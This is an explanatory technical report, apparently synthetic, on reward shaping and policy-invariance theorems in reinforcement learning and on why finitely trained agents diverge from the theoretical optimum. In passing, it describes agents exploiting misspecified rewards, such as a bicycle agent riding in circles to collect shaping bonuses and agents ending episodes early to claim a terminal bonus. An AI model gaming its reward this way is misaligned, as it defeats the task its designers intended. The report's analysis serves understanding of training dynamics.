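# Policy-invariance guarantees and what finitely trained agents learn

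## What a policy-invariance guarantee says and what it leaves out

A policy-invariance guarantee is a theorem that a particular change to the training objective in reinforcement learning leaves the best possible behaviour unchanged, or stops mattering after enough training. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. These guarantees are useful because engineers often change objectives. They add bonus rewards to speed up learning, train the same network on an extra prediction task, or swap one loss function for another, and they want to know that the system will still end up doing the task they set.

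Real training, however, stops after a fixed number of steps, with a network of fixed size and only the data the system has collected. Two runs with the same optimum can therefore produce systems that behave differently.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Researchers usually model the problem as a Markov decision process. At each step, an agent is in a *state*, such as a position on a board or the text written so far, and takes an *action*. It receives a *reward*, a single number, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the state it left and the action it took. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied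 by about 0.37.

The *value function* of a policy gives the expected return from each state when the agent follows that policy. The *Q-function* gives the expected return when the agent first takes a particular action and then follows the policy. An action's *advantage* in a state is its Q-value minus the state's value, so it is positive for actions better than the policy's average. An *optimal policy* has the highest possible expected return. A problem may have several optimal policies, but they all share one value function and one Q-function (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*).

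Two families of learning methods appear throughout this report. *Q-learning* keeps an estimate of the Q-function and, after each step, moves it toward the reward just received plus γ times the best estimated value in the next state. The agent mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. *Policy gradient* methods adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected return fastest. The policy is typically a *softmax*, in which each action has a score θ and is chosen with probability exp(θ) divided by the sum of exp(θ) over all actions.

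### Three guarantees that share a name

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) distinguishes two ways in which a pair of reward functions can be equivalent in a given environment: they can have the same optimal policies, or they can rank all policies in the same order by expected return. The same ranking implies the same optimal policies, but the converse fails. Suppose the agent makes one decision among three actions, with rewards 1, 0.9 and 0 under one reward function and 1, 0 and 0.9 under another. The first action is optimal under both, but an agent that has so far learned only to avoid the worst action will avoid the third action under the first function and the second action under the other. The ranking also covers policies that randomise. Rewards of 1, 0.9, 0 and of 1, 0.4, 0 put the three actions in the same order, but a fair coin flip between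 the first and third actions has an expected reward of 0.5, which is worse than the second action when that action earns 0.9 and better when it earns 0.4.

Skalse and Abate proved exactly which reward changes keep the whole ranking. There are three, in any combination:

- multiplying all rewards by a positive constant;
- potential-based shaping, which adds the discounted change in some function of the state;
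- moving reward among the states an action might lead to, so long as the action's average reward stays the same.

A guarantee that preserves only the optimal policies allows far more changes to the reward. A designer can change the values of inferior actions almost freely, as long as they stay below the value of the best action. We can therefore infer very little from the guarantee about how two suboptimal policies compare under the new reward, and this includes all the policies an agent has partway through training.

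The two properties are easy to confuse because they coincide in the most famous setting. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) studies added rewards that must preserve the optimal policies for every possible task reward and every environment with the same permitted transitions. If the agent's actions can distinguish the possible next states, such an added reward must contribute the same total along every infinite path from a given start. All returns from that start then shift by the same constant, which also preserves the ranking of policies. An added reward that preserves the optimal policies for just one task in one environment need not preserve the ranking.

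The remaining guarantee covers reward changes that affect learning but whose influence disappears in the limit. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, separates such results from exact preservation and puts results that promise only a nearly optimal policy in a still weaker class. One of his examples of fading influence is a 2018 method by Marom and Rosman that gives the agent prior beliefs about the reward and lets their weight decline with experience. Under suitable conditions, Q-learning with this method still finds the original optimal policy. Bahrpeyma also notes that exact preservation does not determine the learner's path over any finite time. A proof that influence fades has a similar gap unless it includes a rate, since the influence may last well beyond the end of the run.

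### What a real run adds

These theorems all describe a learner that has finished learning. A real training run has a finite budget, sampled data instead of exact averages, function approximation, a starting point and a stopping rule.

Function approximation means representing a policy or value function with a limited set of shared parameters instead of one table entry per state. The best policy that a given network can represent, its *restricted optimum*, may therefore differ from the best policy overall. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, give a small example with two equally likely states. Taking a certain action gives a reward of 10 in the first state and −100 in the second, and not taking it gives 0 in both. The best policy overall takes the action only in the first state and averages 5. If one parameter sets the probability p of taking the action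 in both states, the average return is −45p, so the best available policy never takes it.

If the cost changes from 100 to 1, the best policy overall stays the same. But the average return with the shared parameter becomes 4.5p, so the best policy the agent can represent is now always to act, the reverse of what it was before. A guarantee that the ranking of policies stays the same would have ruled this out, because the representable policy that ranked first before the change would still rank first after it.

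### How long the limit can take

The remaining ingredients matter even when the agent can represent every policy. Consider one decision between two actions with rewards 1 and 0, a softmax policy with scores θ₁ and θ₂, and exact gradients, so that no noise enters. Let p be the probability of the better action, which is also the expected reward. Walton (2020), in *A Short Note on Soft-max and Policy Gradients in Bandits Problems*, analysed the continuous-time form of this method, *gradient flow*, in which each score moves at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage:

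dθ₁/dt = p(1 − p)

dθ₂/dt = (1 − p)(0 − p) = −p(1 − p)

The difference θ₁ − θ₂ therefore grows at rate 2p(1 − p). Under the softmax, a small increase in that difference raises p by p(1 − p) times as much. Multiplying the two gives

dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)².

The small probability enters twice: the scores barely move because the policy rarely takes the better action, and a given movement in the scores barely changes p. Integrating from a starting probability p₀ up to one half gives the waiting time

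T = 1/(2p₀) − 1/(2(1 − p₀)) + ln((1 − p₀)/p₀),

and for small p₀ the first term dominates.

| Starting probability of the better action | Time to reach one half |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 |
| 0.01 | 54 |
| 0.001 | 506 |
| 0.000001 | 500,013 |

With a learning rate η, one unit of time corresponds to roughly 1/η updates.

For most of the wait, p stays close to zero. It starts at 0.001 and is still only about 0.005 at time 400. It reaches 0.1 at around time 500 and 0.9 about 13 units later. An engineer who stopped at time 450 would see no sign in the agent's behaviour that the switch was close.

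Suppose two runs with the same reward, algorithm and optimum each train for 1,000 units of time. The run that starts with a 0.001 probability of taking the better action ends with a probability of about 0.999, while the run that starts at 0.000001 stays at about 0.000001. Training until the reward levels off would not help the second run. Its expected reward initially rises by about two trillionths per unit of time, so training would stop at once.

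The same arithmetic shows that even the strongest guarantee doesn't determine how fast an agent learns. Multiplying both rewards by 0.1 leaves every policy's rank unchanged, but the flow runs ten times slower and the wait from 0.001 grows to about 5,064. At time 1,000, the original agent nearly always takes the better action, while the rescaled agent nearly always takes the worse one. A learning rate ten times larger would cancel this difference exactly, but no guarantee about the ranking of policies covers the learning rate, so the engineer has to know to change it.

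### Published results on slow policy gradients

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that, with exact gradients and any finite number of actions, the shortfall in expected reward after t steps is at most of order 1/(c²t). Here c is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in training. The paper also proves that the shortfall cannot shrink faster than 1/t. How long training takes in practice therefore depends on c. If all K actions start out equally likely, c is at least 1/K. From other starts, c can be tiny, and it is generally hard to work out in advance.

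In the two-action example, c is the starting probability because p never falls. With three actions, p can fall. Mei and colleagues used rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and compared two starting policies that both take the worst action 94% of the time. The first gives the best action 5% and the second-best 1%, and the second swaps those figures. The run from the first policy was close to optimal after 100 iterations. In the run from the second, the score of the 0.9 action initially rose more than four times as fast as that of the best action, because it had five times the probability and almost the same advantage. The policy drifted toward the 0.9 action and took more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it.

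Mei and Osband trace this kind of trap to the actions that are worse than the current favourite. These actions pull the average reward below the favourite's, which gives the favourite a positive advantage. Its score then rises at nearly full speed, while the best action's score rises very slowly. Their remedy gives little weight to actions that are both bad and rare. They proved a bound on the escape time for a limiting version that drops below-average actions altogether. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the favourite's probability and the best action's, but it also contains the inverse of the total probability outside the favourite. The two-action example has no third action to pull the average down, and the modified update still needs a time of about 1/(2p₀) to escape.

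Their experiment with a neural network suggests that slow escape also happens outside tables. They first trained a small image classifier to give one fixed wrong digit for every image, for between 1 and 10,000 steps, and then trained it by reward for 10,000 steps. With the ordinary policy gradient, the final error rose steadily with the amount of wrong pretraining, but with the modified update it stayed flat. In a table, both methods converge to the same optimal policy, but the theory behind the modified update no longer holds when states share parameters. In the two-state example with the penalty of 100, the ordinary method correctly drives p to zero, while the limiting version of the modified one settles at p = 1/11, for an average return of about −4.1.

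Problems with many states can be far worse. Agarwal and colleagues had proved that softmax policy gradient converges to an optimal policy in any finite Markov decision process, a result that *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) sets beside a drastic lower bound. The bound comes from Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*. They gave the learner every advantage: exact gradients, a policy that starts uniform, start states spread evenly and at most three actions per state. For discount factors above 0.96 and a large enough set of states S, they built a problem that needs at least

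(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

iterations before the average shortfall in value falls to 0.07, where c₁ and c₂ are fixed constants and η is the learning rate. The exponent itself grows exponentially as γ approaches 1.

The construction is a chain of key states in which learning at one depends on learning at others. Up to constants, each key state's learning time is at least the 1.5th power of the learning time of the state two places before it. If an early state needed 1,000 iterations, the key states two, four and six places later would need about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion. This is a deliberate worst case, and it doesn't show how often ordinary tasks resemble it. It is also specific to the method, since natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each step to the geometry of the policy, has a known bound that does not depend on the number of states. So two algorithms with the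 same reward and the same limit can differ in training time by more than any budget could cover.

Large action sets cause a milder delay. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that, on some problems, softmax gradient ascent needs at least a number of iterations proportional to the number of actions to leave a poor region.

Learning can be faster if the original optimum is given up. Mei and colleagues showed that adding a bonus for randomness in the policy (entropy regularisation) makes the shortfall shrink exponentially in t, though the agent converges to a slightly different policy that never becomes fully deterministic. An objective with the wrong optimum can therefore be the better choice for a training run of limited length.

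Sampling makes learning less predictable. In the usual sampled update, the agent draws an action and changes the scores in proportion to the reward it observes. With rewards of 1 and 0, drawing the worse action changes nothing. Adding 1 to both rewards preserves the ranking of all policies, but each draw of the worse action now moves the policy slightly further toward that action, while the rare draws of the better action change the scores twice as much as before, in the opposite direction. Individual runs therefore differ, even though the average update is the same.

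*A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) shows how noise can derail learning when the learning rate is too high. Lattimore's example has two good actions, whose rewards differ by a small gap Δ, and a number of much worse ones. As the bad actions lose probability, the two good ones gain it, but unless the learning rate is very small, noise drives most of that probability to just one of them. This can be the worse of the two, and the agent then has to learn to prefer the other when it has almost no probability left. Lattimore proved that, with enough bad actions and a learning rate above a constant times Δ², the total reward lost grows in proportion to the length of the run. His positive result requires a rate below Δ²/(8 ln(2n²)) for a run of n steps, which is about 0.0000004 for a gap of 0.01 and a million steps.

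These proofs concern a continuous-time approximation. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) extends the positive result to ordinary step-by-step updates, but the negative result has not yet been proved for them. Lattimore also cites a 2024 theorem by Mei and colleagues under which sampled policy gradient converges to a unique best action with probability one at any learning rate. An engineer choosing a learning rate cannot use that theorem to determine which action the agent will prefer when the training budget runs out.

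### The questions that the cases answer

Seven cases separate these causes from one another.

- Potential-based shaping in a small grid world answers how far behaviour can differ before convergence when the theorem holds exactly and every state has its own table entry.
- The same shaping with neural networks answers what happens once states share parameters.
- The KL penalty, which holds a fine-tuned language model near the model it started from, answers how a known formula for the optimum relates to the model that training delivers.
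- Rewards and losses with a common optimum answer whether the choice among them still matters on a fixed budget.
- Auxiliary losses answer whether an extra objective can change the policy by changing the network it shares.
- Training with hints answers what becomes of behaviour to which the reward is indifferent.
- Interruptible agents and debate, two safety proposals, answer how much of a safety argument survives when its proof describes only the limit of training.

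## Potential-based reward shaping in a small grid world

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the best-known case of a bonus reward going wrong. Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal, using Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning that updates toward the value of the action the agent takes next. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned a reward on the part of each lap that headed toward the goal.

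*Reward shaping* means adding rewards to guide learning. Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the bicycle problem to simple arithmetic. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each step in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. A step forward followed by a step back then earns 2 − 1 = 1, so an agent that repeats the pair forever collects unlimited reward and has no reason to finish. If each step back also carries a penalty of 3, the pair earns 2 − 4 = −2, and heading for the goal is best again.

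### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the *potential*, to each state. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s', add

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to its reward. This is potential-based shaping, and it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The designer can choose a potential that is high near the goal, or one that is entirely misleading, and the theorem still holds.

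The proof is a sum in which almost everything cancels. Over N steps, the added rewards contribute

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_{N−1})] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

to the return. Each potential enters once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives in a state, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. If the task never ends, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero. Shaping then changes the return by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state and not on anything the agent does.

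A loop can still earn a positive shaping reward on its own. If Φ(s) = −10, γ = 0.9, and the agent leaves s and returns two steps later, the loop earns (0.81 − 1) × (−10) = 1.9. But the loop also delays the remaining shaping rewards by two steps, which reduces their discounted value from 10 to 8.1, so the total is 10 with or without the loop.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other added reward that depends only on the transition can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. The reason is easiest to see without discounting. If the added rewards around some loop do not sum to zero, someone can design an environment in which whether the loop is worth taking depends on that sum. If they sum to zero around every loop, the total between two states is the same by every route, and Φ(s) can be defined as the total from some fixed state to s.

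Bahrpeyma notes that the converse rules out only other forms of shaping that are safe for all possible dynamics, although people sometimes read it as ruling out every other useful form. A designer who knows more about the environment may have other safe options. One 2024 method in Bahrpeyma's review, which works in tasks with a definite end, adds bonuses of almost any form and subtracts each in full before the episode finishes.

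### The potential where an episode ends

Most practical tasks end after a finite number of steps, so the term γᴺΦ(s_N) does not vanish. Its value depends on where the episode ends, which depends on the agent's actions. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with potential zero, the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ. For any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, the first ending has the higher shaped reward, even though its original reward is lower.

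Setting the potential to zero in whichever state the episode ends fixes this. The final step then removes all the potential the agent has built up, and the two endings are worth 0 and 100 again. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward to zero on the final step, but that fails because the states just before the two endings can have unequal potentials, which causes the same problem one step earlier.

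The condition also applies to time limits. If every episode stops after 250 steps, the agent's final state counts as terminal for that episode and needs a potential of zero. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it and continue. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, use the same convention for tasks of fixed length and bound the reward a learner loses in finite time with one kind of potential.

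### Why exact gradients do not change

The cancellation works for every policy, not just the best one. With shaping, a policy's value V(s) and Q-value Q(s, a) become

V(s) − Φ(s) and Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

A policy that scores 3 points less than the best policy before shaping still scores 3 points less afterwards. Potential-based shaping therefore preserves the whole ranking of policies, which is the stronger of the two equivalences that Skalse and Abate distinguished.

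Potential-based shaping also preserves the advantages, since the same Φ(s) cancels in Q − V. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, use this fact to explain why shaping leaves the policy gradient unchanged. Shaping changes the expected return from the start by a constant, which has zero gradient whether the policy is a softmax table or a neural network.

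With exact gradients, shaping has no effect, even on a run that stops early. The slow two-action learner described earlier takes just as long to learn whatever the potential, whereas scaling down its rewards made it take longer. Any effect of potential-based shaping on a policy gradient learner must come from sampling, errors in value estimates or how the agent explores. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), a study of a simulated running robot, likewise gives function approximation and exploration as reasons the theory may not describe practice.

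Sampling is the simplest of these. In an episode with a single step, shaping replaces the reward r with r − Φ(s). Suppose every action earns 1, so there is nothing to learn and the average update is zero. Without shaping, each update still makes the sampled action more likely, with a strength of 1. A potential of 1 removes this noise. A potential of 3 turns the reward into −2, which doubles the size of each update and quadruples the variance. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) shows that, in general, the variance rises if the potential is positive and more than twice the reward of every action. The paper notes that this can easily happen when a designer uses the value of an optimal policy as the potential while the agent's own policy is still poor.

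By contrast, errors in value estimates can also change the average update. To reduce noise, many policy gradient methods discount future terms by γλ per step instead of γ, with λ below 1. Schulman and colleagues showed that their version is equivalent to shaping the reward with an estimated value function and then discounting by γλ. But the potentials cancel only when the shaping and the later discounting use the same factor. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, about 5% of the next state's potential remains, along with smaller shares of later ones. These remainders bias the gradient unless the estimated values are exact.

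### Shaping as a choice of starting values

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two tabular Q-learners. One starts with Q-values Q₀(s, a) and receives shaping rewards. The other starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives no shaping rewards. If both go through the same experiences, every update changes their tables by the same amount.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the two tables have changed equally so far, so the second learner's estimates are still higher by Φ(s) in each state s. The first learner's update includes the shaping reward γΦ(s') − Φ(s). The second learner's higher estimates contribute the same amount to its update, because the next state's estimate adds γΦ(s') after discounting and the update subtracts the current estimate, which includes Φ(s). The two corrections are therefore identical, and the tables still differ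 by Φ(s).

The learners will also choose actions with the same probabilities if their choice depends only on the differences between Q-values in a state. This is true of greedy choice, softmax choice and *ε-greedy* choice, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimate. In all these cases, shaping has the same effect as changing the initial Q-values.

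Wiewiora's equivalence is narrower than the shaping theorem:

- It fails for a rule that uses the absolute size of the Q-values. If an agent picks actions in proportion to Q-values of 1 and 2, it takes the second action two thirds of the time, but after adding 10 to both it takes that action only 12/23 of the time.
- It covers a potential that stays fixed. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on an extension of the theorem to potentials that change during training, but no single set of initial values can reproduce a changing potential.
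- It assumes a table. A neural network cannot generally add an arbitrary Φ(s) to its initial output in each state and then keep that offset as its shared parameters change.

Within those limits, a potential carries the same risks as initial Q-values. Wiewiora cites results for tasks in which an agent has to find a goal. If the initial Q-values are too low, the time to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high and the environment is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially, because the agent tries another action when one turns out worse than estimated. A potential that preserves the optimal policy can therefore still make the goal extremely hard to find.

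### Two equally good routes

A task with one decision can show the effect. From the start state S, action L leads to state x and action R leads to state y, both with no reward. From either state, the next step ends the episode with a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, both routes have a return of 0.9. The learning rate is 0.5, all Q-values start at 0, and the agent always chooses the action with the highest Q-value, breaking ties at random.

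Without shaping, the first visit to x raises the estimate there from 0 to 0.5 but leaves Q(S, L) at 0, because the agent updates Q(S, L) before it receives any reward. The second time the agent takes L, Q(S, L) rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, which is above Q(S, R), so the agent takes L from then on. The same happens with R, so the agent settles on whichever route it takes twice first, which is L half the time.

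Now set Φ(x) = 1 and every other potential to 0. The move to x earns a shaping reward of 0.9, and the final step from x earns 1 − 1 = 0. The return from L is still 0.9. But the first time the agent takes L, Q(S, L) rises to 0.45, and the agent takes L from then on. If it takes R first, Q(S, R) stays at 0 and the next choice is another coin flip. The agent therefore settles on L with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

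The size of the potential makes no difference here, since Φ(x) = 0.001 also gives three quarters, but its sign does. With Φ(x) = −1, the first try of L lowers Q(S, L) to −0.45, so the agent avoids L and every run settles on R. All these agents earn the highest possible return. But if the route through x crosses a flower bed that the reward ignores, the share of agents that end up trampling it is 0, 1/2 or 3/4 depending on the potential, even though the potential does not affect the optimum.

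The agents can also settle on a worse route. If the route through x gives a reward of 0.8 instead of 1, R is the only optimal choice. The early comparisons still come out the same way, so a greedy agent settles on L half the time without shaping and three quarters of the time with Φ(x) = 1. R is optimal in both problems, as the theorem implies, but a learner that stops exploring may never discover this.

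Exploration corrects the mistake slowly. An agent that has settled on L values it at about 0.72, and its estimate for R passes that only after it has taken R five times in total. If the agent acts at random in 10% of episodes, it tries R in 5% of them, so five tries take about 100 episodes on average. If it acts at random in 1% of episodes, five tries take about 1,000.

### The ideal potential on a 25-by-25 grid

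If shaping amounts to choosing initial values, the best potential seems to be the correct values. Ng and colleagues suggested approximating V*, the value function of an optimal policy. In their grid world, where a move succeeds 80% of the time and each step gives a reward of −1, they estimated V* as −d/0.8, where d is the number of steps to the goal.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, tested reward shaping with a potential of exactly V*. Their agent had to cross a 25-by-25 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, and the only reward was for reaching the goal. With this potential, every optimal move earns a shaped reward of exactly 0 and every other move earns less. An agent that could recognise that a reward of 0 meant the move was optimal would only have to find such a move once in each state.

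The result depended on the initial Q-values. Tabular Q-learning did not converge within 100,000 steps when they were all 1 or all −1. It converged quickly when they were all 0, although its performance took many more steps to stabilise. A fourth value, very close to 0, removed that instability. The paper gives this value as 0.01 but describes it as pessimistic about the optimal actions, which suggests that −0.01 was meant.

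The first update in a state shows why. Müller and Kudenko point out that this update raises a Q-value only if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ) times the initial Q-value. The table shows the first update for a state 40 steps from the goal, with γ = 0.95 and a learning rate of 0.1, as in the paper's later grid tests. In that state, the shaped reward is 0 for a step toward the goal and about −0.013 for a step away.

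| Initial Q-values | Change after a step toward the goal | Change after a step away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0050 | −0.0063 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.0013 |
| −0.01 | +0.00005 | −0.0013 |
| −1 | +0.0050 | +0.0037 |

If the initial values are −1, the estimates for good and bad moves both rise, so a greedy agent repeats whichever move it tries first, even if that move leads away from the goal. At γ = 0.95, this happens in every state 15 or more steps from the goal. If the initial values are 1, both estimates fall, so even the best move looks worse than an untried one and the agent keeps switching moves. If they are 0, a good move keeps its value but ties with every untried move, which fits the slow stabilisation. Only initial values slightly below zero let a good move rise above the untried ones while a bad move falls below them.

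The error in the starting values also shrinks slowly. The grid has 625 cells with four moves in each, so the table has about 2,500 entries. Over 100,000 steps, each entry is updated 40 times on average. If the entries far from the goal all fall together from 1, each update removes only 0.1 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.5% of the excess, and 40 updates remove about 18%. In terms of Wiewiora's equivalence, the agent starts with the true value of every state plus an error of 1. That error is large, because the true values range only from about 0.09 in the start cell to 1 beside the goal.

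### Shifting the potential by a constant

Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to leave the initial Q-values alone and move the potential instead. They add b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state. The shaping reward for a move between two such states then changes by

γb/(γ − 1) − b/(γ − 1) = b.

To cancel the mismatch, they choose b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, where Q₀ is the initial Q-value and r is the task's ordinary reward per step. With γ = 0.95, Q₀ = 1 and r = 0, b is 0.05 and the potential falls by 1. This offsets the initial value of 1, so by Wiewiora's equivalence the shaped agent learns as if it had started with Q-values of Φ(s). The shift preserves the difference in potential between any two non-terminal states and changes every policy's return from a given start by the same amount.

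Müller and Kudenko tested the shift with a potential based on the distance to the goal. If the potential rises evenly from 0 to 1 on a 25-by-25 grid, each of the 48 steps to the goal raises it by about 0.021. The discount takes away 5% of the new potential, which exceeds this gain once the potential passes about 0.4. For more than half of the journey, a step towards the goal therefore has a negative shaping reward and can look worse than an untried move with a value of 0. Müller and Kudenko instead used a potential that grows exponentially with progress, with a base of 32. Each step then multiplies the potential by about 1.075, which is enough to outweigh the discount factor of 0.95.

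In the first set of tests, the task gave a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The researchers tried initial Q-values of −1, 0 and 1 and several constant shifts for each, with five training runs per setting. For each initial value, only the matching shift led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. With the other shifts, performance did not improve. Five runs per setting is few, and all used a fixed exploration rate of 5%, so more exploration might have prevented some of the failures. But the settings differed only in the initial Q-values and in a constant that cannot change the optimal policy, and these differences affected whether the agent learned that policy within 250,000 steps.

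The second set replaced the goal reward with a reward of −1 per step. The optimal policy was the same, and again only one shift for each initial value led to convergence, but this time some runs converged very quickly and others never did. Some of the runs with a wrong shift also improved toward the end, because constant negative rewards make initial values near zero optimistic, which encourages the agent to try everything.

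The failures with the correct shift came from the zero-potential rule at the end of an episode. With Q₀ = 0 and a reward of −1 per step, b is 1 and the potential of every ordinary state falls by 20. A terminal state must keep a potential of zero, so entering one earns an extra 20. The researchers stopped episodes after 250 steps and treated the agent's state at that point as terminal. The agent's table did not include elapsed time, so the extra reward raised the value of moving into that cell. Some agents then spent later episodes moving back and forth into a cell where an earlier episode had timed out. Random exploration would eventually have led them to the goal often enough to correct this, but not within the training budget.

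When Q-values are stored in a table, an engineer can avoid some of this trouble by following Wiewiora's advice and initializing them with the potential rather than using shaping rewards. A neural network has no separate entry for each state, so Müller and Kudenko proposed shifting the potential instead. They also tested the shift with neural networks.

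## Potential-based shaping with neural networks

A deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network. It learns from random batches of past steps, which it stores in a *replay buffer*. Müller and Kudenko trained DQNs with shifted potentials on two standard control tasks, with ten training runs per setting. As in their grid world, a shift with parameter b adds b to the reward for every ordinary step. With γ = 0.99, it also adds 100b to the reward for the step that ends the episode.

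In Cart Pole, the agent pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. It earns a reward of 1 per step until the pole tips too far, the cart leaves its track or 500 steps have passed. The potential increased as the pole became more upright. Shaped agents reliably learned faster and reached better policies than unshaped agents when b was zero or negative, but they scored close to zero when b was positive.

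The bonus for ending the episode probably explains this. Ignoring the original potential, a shift with b = 1 gives a reward of 2 for an ordinary step and 101 for the step that drops the pole. Balancing for all 500 steps is still better, with a return of about 199, so the optimal policy is unchanged. But an untrained network's estimates lie roughly between −1 and 1. The agent receives the reward of 101 the first time it drops the pole, but it can learn the value of balancing only by adding up many small rewards.

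In Mountain Car, the agent has to rock a car back and forth to climb out of a valley, and it receives a reward of −1 at each step. The potential was the car's speed. Agents solved the task reliably only with b = 0 and b = 1, and they did best with b = 1. Setting b = 1 cancels the −1 on ordinary steps and makes the final step worth 99. This bonus for ending the episode ruined performance in Cart Pole, but it helps in Mountain Car because the goal is to end the episode.

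Müller and Kudenko chose the shift to match the initial Q-values in the grid world, but not with neural networks, because training a network on some states also changes its estimates for states the agent has never visited.

### A humanoid robot learning to run

Running on two legs is a much larger problem. For *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, researchers at MIT trained a simulated humanoid to run at commanded speeds and turning rates. A neural network controlled ten leg joints and was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Each run used 4,096 simulated robots in parallel for 1,000 iterations of 24 steps, or about 98 million steps across all robots.

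The baseline reward increased when the robot matched the commands, decreased with jerky movements and high torque, and dropped by 100 if the robot lost its balance or hit itself. The researchers designed three extra terms, which were highest when the torso was upright, the body was 0.6 metres above the ground, and the legs were symmetrical and pointed straight ahead. Direct shaping added these terms to the reward at every step, which can change the optimal policy. Potential-based shaping used the same terms as potentials, so it rewarded only improvements. The researchers ran each version ten times and scored every run by the baseline reward alone.

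| Training reward | Variance of the score across ten runs | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline only | 2.025 | Legs turned inward; episodes often ended early in fast turns |
| Baseline and direct shaping | 1.905 | Legs straight; average height 0.596 m |
| Baseline and potential-based shaping | 0.946 | Legs straight; average height 0.639 m |

All three versions learned to run. Potential-based shaping gave a slightly higher score slightly sooner.

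Some of these results are what an engineer would expect from the theorem. Direct shaping held the robot almost exactly at the 0.6-metre target and lowered its score a little, whereas potential-based shaping let it run taller and score higher. When the weight of each shaping term was varied from a tenth to ten times its normal value, scores stayed similar under potential-based shaping but fell under heavier direct shaping. The upright-torso term lowered them most, because a running body naturally leans and sways.

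The inward-turned legs are a reason not to rely on the theorem alone. The baseline and potential-based rewards have the same optimal policies, so an engineer relying only on the theorem would have predicted the same gait from both. The researchers' most likely explanation is that turning the legs inward made the robot more stable from side to side, which helped it avoid falling penalties early in training. The habit then persisted, although it seemed to hurt the robot in fast turns. Direct shaping, which does not preserve the optimum, also straightened the legs, so the improvement came from the information in the shaping terms and had little to do with invariance.

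The difference in variance may be due to chance. The largest variance ratio is 2.1, but with ten runs per version, a standard test for comparing variances requires a ratio of about four for significance at the 5% level.

The theorem also did not strictly apply. The researchers found training unstable when they discounted the potential, so they set γ to 1 in the shaping term while PPO kept a discount factor of 0.99. They acknowledge that this gives up policy invariance. The size of the violation follows from splitting the reward they used:

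Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s').

The bracket is proper potential-based shaping, and the remainder is direct shaping at 1% strength. With the weights in this experiment, the remainder is at most 0.06 per step, compared with up to 15 for following the commands. A reward that small can change the optimal policy only where the alternatives earn almost the same baseline reward. Leg posture might be such a case, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the direct reward helped to straighten the legs.

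The undiscounted version probably trained better because discounting can make good steps look bad, as it did in the grid world. With γ = 0.99, a robot that holds a perfect posture loses reward equal to 1% of its potential at every step. A learner that has not yet estimated the later rewards correctly can mistake this for a penalty on the posture.

### Exploration bonuses that the agent pays back

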